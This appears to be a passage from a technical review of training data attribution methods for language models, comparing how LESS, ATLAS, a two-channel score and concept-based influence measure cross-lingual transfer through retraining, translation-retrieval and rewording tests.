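|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 |

Data selected by gradient scores beat random data for every model. For Llama-2-7B, choosing samples by matching words did no better than random selection, so the gradients provided useful information that word matching did not. This is good evidence that gradient scores can find useful training data.

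Better performance after retraining on high-scoring samples is poor evidence that the scores explain what a model has learned. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B both did better with data chosen using Llama-2-7B's gradients than with data chosen using their own, although for Mistral the difference is within the variation between runs. If a score measured what a particular model learns from each sample, we would expect that model's own gradients to work best.

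Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, tried a cheaper version that uses only the gradient of the model's output layer. For the token at position $t$, that gradient is

$$(p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ is the vector of probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the last internal vector. The model produces all of these when it reads the text, so there is no need to calculate gradients for the layers below. The researchers selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 samples from a pool of 197,196 and tested four models on five tasks, including TyDiQA. LESSER frequently beat random selection. On TyDiQA with Llama-2-7B, the full LESS method did better.

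Over all 60 combinations of model, task and size, the absolute difference between the scores of LESS and LESSER averaged 1.3 points, even though the two methods ranked individual samples differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the combined gradients of the selected samples, which were more similar between LESS and LESSER than between LESS and the other methods they compared. Different sets of samples can therefore have similar effects on the model, so one selection could contain far more French than the other and lead to nearly the same accuracy.

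In *LangGPS*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) used LESS as a baseline in a more multilingual setting. Their training pool had 97,696 instruction samples in 31 languages. For each of six tests, they took three target examples from each of ten languages. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over selections of 1%, 3% and 5%.

| Test | Random | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 31.2 | 35.1 |
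| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 55.4 | 68.3 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| MKQA (open questions) | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | 61.1 | 65.2 |
| XLSum (summaries) | 22.5 | 21.9 |

LESS won on five of the six tests, but the XNLI results suggest that such gains may have little to do with language. This version of XNLI has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. With 1% of the data chosen at random, the model scored 10% in Arabic and about 11% in Hindi and Chinese. Ye and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named the right option and no other, so the model must often have failed to name exactly one. With samples chosen by LESS, it scored between 28% and 30% in these languages, which is no better than guessing. The selected samples probably taught it to answer in the required form. With 3% of the data, LESS led by only 0.7 points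 on average.

Ye and colleagues' method keeps the samples that the model separates most clearly by language, then applies LESS to them. This raised the XStoryCloze score from 68.3 to 72.3 and XNLI from 35.1 to 37.0, but slightly lowered XQuAD. Ye and colleagues suggest that the less separable samples may act as bridges between languages. If so, scores on some tests rose even though the method had discarded many of the samples most likely to support sharing between languages.

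If a model trained on the selected samples outperforms one trained on random samples, the result validates the selected set as a whole. The set may help because of its subject matter, answer format or quality, and its mix of languages may be incidental. In one case, LESS matched a Bengali question with an English sample that posed a similar task. Accuracy is also an imprecise check on the influence scores, since *LESS* notes that a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers.

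To test a breakdown of influential samples by language, researchers would have to change the samples' language but keep their content. With parallel data, they could select a training set for Spanish, replace every French sample in it with its German translation, and train again. If Spanish accuracy stayed the same, the French samples would have been useful for their content, and their share of the set would not be evidence that French itself mattered.

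### Training on pairs of languages

*ATLAS* measures transfer between languages without scoring any samples. The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, some on one language and some on an equal mix of two. They then compared how much text each needed to reach the same loss in the target language. If the single-language model reaches a certain loss after $d_{\text{mono}}$ tokens and the bilingual model reaches it after $d_{\text{bi}}$ tokens in total, the transfer score from source language $s$ to target language $t$ is

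$$\text{BTS}_{s \to t} = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

Only half of the bilingual model's text is in the target language. If the other half neither helps nor harms, the model needs twice as many tokens as the monolingual model, and the score is 0. The researchers set $d_{\text{mono}}$ to 42 billion tokens, so a bilingual model that needs 75.6 billion scores 0.2, and one that needs 96.6 billion scores −0.3.

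The main chart covers 30 × 30 languages and the full matrix covers 38 × 38, but most of the values are estimates. The researchers trained bilingual models for every pairing of ten languages, including English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese but not Korean. They estimated the rest from how fine-tuning a large multilingual model on one language changed its loss on the others. In cross-validation, these estimates explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

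*ATLAS* agrees most clearly with the attribution shares on French and Spanish. Its transfer scores between the two languages are highly symmetric, and in Choenni and colleagues' original counts each language was the other's largest foreign source on PAWS-X and MARC. Writing systems also matter in both studies. In *ATLAS*, pairs of languages with the same script had an average transfer score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. In the attribution lists, Korean and Chinese were the most isolated languages. Russian fits this pattern less well because it was not isolated on XNLI.

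*ATLAS* and the attribution lists disagree mainly about English. In *ATLAS*, English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 target languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. In the attribution lists, it often doesn't stand out. For German tests on PAWS-X, it supplied fewer of the 100 most influential training samples than French or Spanish. English does usually have the highest average scores in the parallel datasets, but Choenni and colleagues attribute this to translation. That explanation doesn't work for *ATLAS*, which trained on ordinary web text.

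There is no reason to expect the two orderings to match. *ATLAS* covers pretraining from scratch, where a model can learn a lot from English text that helps it with German. The attribution scores cover only fine-tuning, when XLM-R had already been pretrained on both languages. *ATLAS* also measures loss on running text, while the classifiers assign a single label to a sentence pair or a review.

The transfer score includes harmful effects that a top-100 list leaves out. A second language takes up part of the model's capacity, and all of its text affects the score, whether helpful or not. French could therefore provide many of the best matches for Spanish test samples and still slow learning in Spanish overall.

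Researchers could make the two kinds of measurement easier to compare by fine-tuning XLM-R on each of the five PAWS-X languages alone and on every pair of them. That would take 15 models, or 150 with ten random seeds each. At ten minutes per run, the 150 runs would take about a day on one machine. Researchers could then check whether the languages with the largest shares in the Spanish lists also improve Spanish accuracy most.

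Even then, a share could not show that a language does better on its own. In *ATLAS*, Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative transfer with all the other languages. A top-100 list for an Urdu test sample would still contain 100 samples, many of which could come from other languages.

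## Retrieval tests with known translations

Retraining shows whether a group of samples mattered, but each group requires training a new model. A retrieval test needs less compute and uses samples with an obvious connection. It mixes the translations of an English question with those of other questions, then ranks them all by influence score for the English question. If the method tracks content across languages, the question's own translations should rank highest.

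A method can pass this test without measuring influence. For example, machine-translating everything into English and searching for matching words would probably find most of the translations without using the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training texts by how similar the model's internal vectors for them are to its vectors for an output, but explicitly does not claim that the texts influenced the output.

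In one test in *Under the Influence*, word matching beat every influence method. The researchers trained small English models with and without the sentences that use reflexives such as "himself". Without those sentences, even their larger models did no better than chance at preferring "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", so the models trained with them had presumably learned the difference from them. The researchers then ranked training sentences by how much higher each one scored for the correct version than for the wrong one. In the largest model, at most 30% of the top ten were reflexive sentences. With BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, 100% were, because the two versions differ only in the pronoun.

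A method can also fail a translation test and still measure influence correctly. If a model already solves the French version of a problem with near certainty, training on that version hardly changes the parameters. A different problem with the same solution steps may then help more with the English version. In the reflexive experiment, many high-scoring sentences without a reflexive still seemed relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun.

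So a translation test is mainly useful for finding out which connections between languages a method can detect.

### Ninety questions in four languages

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three small instruction-tuned models in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. They used the first 50 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and 40 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The MMLU questions included ten each on college biology, clinical knowledge, college medicine and medical genetics.

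The tests use translations of every question into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish as candidates, with one pool of 200 for maths (GSM8K) and another of 160 for medicine (MMLU). The score for each English question is the fraction of the four highest-ranked candidates that are its own translations. A perfect method scores 1, while random ranking scores 1/50 on GSM8K and 1/40 on MMLU on average.

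The best score in each row is in bold.

| Test and model | Random | Embeddings | DataInf | LESS | HyperINF | Two-channel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.419 | 0.469 | **0.694** | 0.625 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-4B | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.188 | 0.356 | **0.525** |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.313 | 0.319 | 0.606 | **0.625** |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.070 | 0.140 | 0.370 | **0.600** |
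| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.140 | 0.450 | **0.745** |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.020 | 0.370 | 0.175 | 0.355 | 0.645 | **0.930** |

The embedding method compares the model's final internal vectors, averaged over each text. Ren and colleagues' own method, the two-channel score, has the best result in five of the six rows, but HyperINF beats it by 11 translations out of 160 on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B. That lead may be due to chance, because with only 40 questions each score could have a standard error of up to 0.08. The two-channel score's lead on GSM8K with the same model, 0.600 against 0.370, is less likely to be due to chance.

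The established methods give surprisingly different results. DataInf and HyperINF approximate the same quantity and differ mainly in how they invert the curvature, yet on the maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, one finds 7% of the translations and the other 37%. Results also depend on the model. HyperINF finds 69% of the medical translations with Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 36% with Qwen3-4B for the same questions.

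*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of attribution methods may give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Someone could do the same to support a claim about languages.

### What the pool leaves out

Each language's share of the top four results would be useless for judging these methods. A perfect method puts one translation from each language in the top four, so every language has a share of 25%, but a random ranking also gives every language 25% on average.

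The pools contain no English candidates, so we can't tell whether the French version of a problem would outrank an unrelated English problem. This comparison determines an in-language share. Adding the other 49 English maths problems to the pool would be easy. A method with a perfect score on the present test could still rank all 49 above the first translation.

Numbers may also make the maths test easier than it looks. A translated problem normally keeps its quantities, so a method could recognise it by the digits alone. Ren and colleagues do not compare against a search for matching numbers, or test translations with different numbers. On two of the three models, the two-channel score does much better on maths than on medical questions, which have fewer numbers to match.

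The test also doesn't require the model to have trained on any of the translations. The two-channel score estimates what one further training step on a candidate would do, so even a perfect result would not show that a translation had influenced the model.

Ren and colleagues used their scores to choose training data, but from English GSM8K problems and for models without instruction tuning. Llama-3.2-3B started at 10.7% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 69 problems, 1% of those available, it reached 20.2% with the two-channel selection, 22.9% with a random selection and 24.8% with LESS. With 5% of the problems, the two-channel selection led with 31.3%, against 30.1% for LESS and 29.5% for a random selection. In the translation test on the instruction-tuned version of this model, the two-channel score had found 93% of the maths translations and LESS only 36%, so the method that found more translations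 did not always select more useful training data.

### Shared tokens and the shared output matrix

The two-channel score separates two ways in which a training step on one token can affect the prediction of another. It uses the same two vectors as LESSER's output-layer gradient, $p$ for the model's probabilities and $e_y$ for the correct token. Ren and colleagues call

$$g = e_y - p$$

the token force. It says which tokens the step makes more likely and which it makes less likely. The model computes its predictions by multiplying its last internal vector by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. For a test token $o$ and a training token $u$, the two channels are

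$$\text{CH1} = (g_o \cdot g_u)\,(h_{L,o} \cdot h_{L,u})$$

$$\text{CH2} = (W^\top g_o)\cdot(W^\top g_u)\,\Big(\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} h_{\ell,o}\cdot h_{\ell,u} + \kappa\Big)$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the normalised internal vector at layer $\ell$ and $\kappa$ counts matching tokens in the two contexts. The influence of one text on another is the sum over all pairs of tokens. Computing it takes no gradients, only quantities that the model produces while reading the texts.

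The first channel is the effect of changing the output matrix $W$. It depends on direct overlap between tokens, and is large when the two forces push the same vocabulary entries in the same direction. The second channel estimates the effect of changing the layers below. Those layers receive every training signal through $W$, so two forces on different tokens can have similar effects if the tokens have similar rows in $W$.

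For example, take a vocabulary of four words and an output matrix with two columns.

| Token | Row of $W$ | English force | French force |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| bone | (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |
| cœur | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| os | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | −0.4 |

In the English sample, the correct word is "heart", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 and "bone" 0.4. The French sample is the same but with French words. The two forces have no entries in common, so their dot product in the first channel is 0. In the second channel, passing them through $W$ gives (0.4, −0.4) for English and (0.32, −0.32) for French, with a dot product of 0.256. Two identical English forces would give 0.32 in both channels, so the French sample has 80% of the effect of an identical English sample in the second channel and none in the first.

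The model's lists of most likely tokens for a question and its real translation usually overlap a little. Ren and colleagues compared the list for each English question with the lists for its translations. The average Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either) was below 0.15.

Their results mostly fit this account. In tests within one language, where the related samples shared a task and many output tokens, the first channel alone was almost perfect, and adding the second helped little or not at all. In the translation test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first channel alone scored 0.445 on the maths problems and 0.488 on the medical questions. Adding the second raised these scores by about 0.16 and 0.14.

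A related test gave less clear results. For each maths problem that a model had answered wrongly, Ren and colleagues ranked a stored set of translated worked examples and checked whether the top-ranked example was the same problem. The second channel raised the success rate from 86% to 100% for Llama-3.2-3B, but lowered it from 48% to 47% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 43% to 39% for Qwen3-1.7B.

The second channel is also the less accurate part of the approximation. Before any training on the new kind of data, it often estimates the size of an effect well but gets the sign wrong, so helpful samples look harmful and harmful ones look helpful. About 100 training steps largely fix this. Ren and colleagues used such a warm-up when selecting training data, but they mention none for the translation test.

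### One Bengali question

*LESS* contains an example in which gradients seem unaffected by language. The researchers used a single Bengali question from TyDiQA to search their pool of instruction samples. The question comes with a passage on the history of Bengal and asks when Bengal was divided (the answer is 1905).

The researchers compared the top choice of three methods:

- BM25 chose a Bengali sample in which the model has to fill in a missing word in a text about cricket.
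- A comparison of internal vectors chose a Bengali sample about classifying hateful posts.
- LESS chose an English question about a passage on quantum computers, which asks in which year researchers showed that such computers were possible. The answer is 1998.

The English sample is the better match for the task, since both questions come with a passage and ask for a year. The Bengali answer is in Bengali numerals, so matching digits can't explain the choice.

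This example is a single question, chosen to illustrate the method. The researchers don't report how often LESS prefers an English sample of the right task to a Bengali sample of the wrong one, or how many of its choices for TyDiQA are in each language. They do report that the other two methods' top ten choices were also Bengali samples of tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, and that LESS took many of its samples for TyDiQA from a collection with many questions about passages. The latter finding suggests that the example isn't an isolated case.

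The training results are consistent with this. Llama-2-7B scored 46.8 on TyDiQA after training on samples chosen by their internal vectors, about 6 points lower than after training on random samples. This may be partly because the method chose Bengali samples from unrelated tasks.

LESS found an English match for a Bengali question but missed 86% of the maths translations on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the Bengali question, it only had to recognise the same kind of task. Every candidate in Ren and colleagues' pools was the same kind of task, so there it had to recognise the same problem. LESS may be good at recognising tasks but poor at recognising specific problems. If so, a French sample in its list would be evidence that the task carries over between languages, but not that the model used that sample's particular content.

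### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

Translation changes almost every token in a question, and much smaller changes can alter which samples score highest. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the target examples for each of five tests, changing minor details of wording or format but not the content. They selected the top 5% of a training pool with each version and measured how similar the selections were.

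The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between selections. Two random selections would have a similarity of about 3%.

| Test | LESS, Llama-2-7B | LESS, Qwen3-4B | Gu and colleagues' method, Llama-2-7B | Gu and colleagues' method, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41% | 63% | 42% | 50% |
| MMLU | 62% | 57% | 76% | 68% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 69% | 49% | 72% | 67% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 13% | 52% | 22% |
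| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 23% | 18% | 49% | 37% |

On HellaSwag, the researchers changed only the wording of the instruction. The two lists LESS selected were of equal length and had a similarity of 23%, which means they shared about 37% of their samples. Nearly two-thirds of the selection therefore depended on the wording, and with Qwen3-4B more than two-thirds did. LESS was far more stable on MMLU, where about three-quarters of the samples stayed the same for both models.

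Gu and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking training samples with gradients from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are strong but change little when the wording changes. They then combine this ranking with one from a separate text-embedding model. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network. Körner and colleagues found that the middle layers had learned most of what their model needed for translation well before the end of training, so gradients from these layers might also depend less on language. Recomputing a language breakdown for each layer would show whether the in-language share is lower in the middle layers.

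A more stable selection was not necessarily much more useful. Gu and colleagues report that training Qwen3-4B on their selections worked significantly better than training it on random samples, but they report no significant advantage over LESS. Different selections can work about equally well as training data, as the comparison of LESS and LESSER also suggested. That is reassuring for someone who only wants good training data, but less so for someone who wants to know which samples or languages an answer depended on.

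### Tracing a concept instead of a text

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the problem starts with the query. An influence function estimates which training samples make one exact text more likely, and that text contains much besides what the researcher wants to explain.

In their example, a model fine-tuned partly on hostile opinions answers a question about revenge by recommending a weapon. The answer also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. When the researchers grouped the most influential training samples by theme, ordinary influence functions led to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. These have little to do with the violence, but some fit the wording of the answer. Samples full of legal terms may have made that wording more likely, so the scores aren't necessarily wrong, but the researchers wanted to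 find the samples that led to the violent recommendation.

Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on the text with the strength of a concept inside the model. They choose a direction $v$ among the model's internal vectors, such as one associated with malicious answers, and measure how far the internal vector $a(x)$ for a test text points along it. Up to sign, the score of a training sample is

$$\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

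The rest of the formula is the same as for ordinary influence functions. With this score, the top themes in the revenge example included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

The researchers also tested the scores by retraining models on four datasets in which half the samples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the samples with the highest concept scores made the retrained models less malicious than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. On a collection of real conversations, however, a much simpler method that measured how strongly each sample activated the direction, without using gradients, worked best.

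One could look for a direction that responds to the same fact in Spanish and French, and trace that instead of the whole Spanish answer. Spanish word endings would then affect the ranking less. But choosing a direction because it works in both languages would also favour samples from both, so this choice would partly explain a higher French share. Kowal and colleagues don't test their method across languages.

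### Shared tokens or shared learning

A method's sensitivity to tokens can inflate the share it assigns to the question's language. Suppose ten English training samples help with an English question and their ten French translations help just as much, so the correct shares are 50% each. LESS found only 14% of the maths translations on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A method that found all ten English samples but found the French ones at that rate would list one or two French samples, and the English share would be about 88%. A low French share can mean that French samples contributed little or that the method failed to detect their contribution.

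Some of the difference between languages is real, however. In the example with "heart" and "cœur", the French training step changes the French rows of the output matrix but not the English ones. The French sample therefore helps less with the English prediction, so a correct influence score should be lower. Shared tokens lead to a wrong conclusion only if the score exaggerates this difference, or if a researcher mistakes it for a difference in what the model learned about the task.

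The classifiers that Choenni and colleagues studied should suffer less from this. Their model chooses between the same two labels in every language, so a French and a Spanish sample with the same label push the output in the same direction. Input words can still overlap, which affects the gradients of the token embeddings. In Ren and colleagues' models, leaving matching context tokens out of the two-channel score hardly changed the rankings, which usually correlated with the originals above 0.999. This is weak evidence about XLM-R, because the models and scores differ, but it counts against the idea that shared spelling alone produces the in-language shares.

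The cosine scores were also sensitive to translations, since many of the cross-language samples in the XNLI and PAWS-X lists were reinforcing. But the rate of reinforcing samples was lowest for Korean tests, so the scores may be less effective at matching Korean with the European languages than at matching those languages with one another.

A translation test on the same fine-tuned classifier could measure this directly. Each of the 2,000 Spanish training pairs in PAWS-X could serve as a query, with the other 9,999 pairs as candidates. The candidates would include Spanish pairs with other content, whereas Ren and colleagues' pools had no such same-language candidates for English. If the French versions usually ranked near the top and the Korean versions far below unrelated Spanish pairs, the low Korean share in the Spanish lists would be weak evidence of whether Korean samples had useful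 content. To find out whether the model or the score caused the low Korean rankings, researchers would still have to retrain without the Korean versions and see whether Spanish predictions changed.
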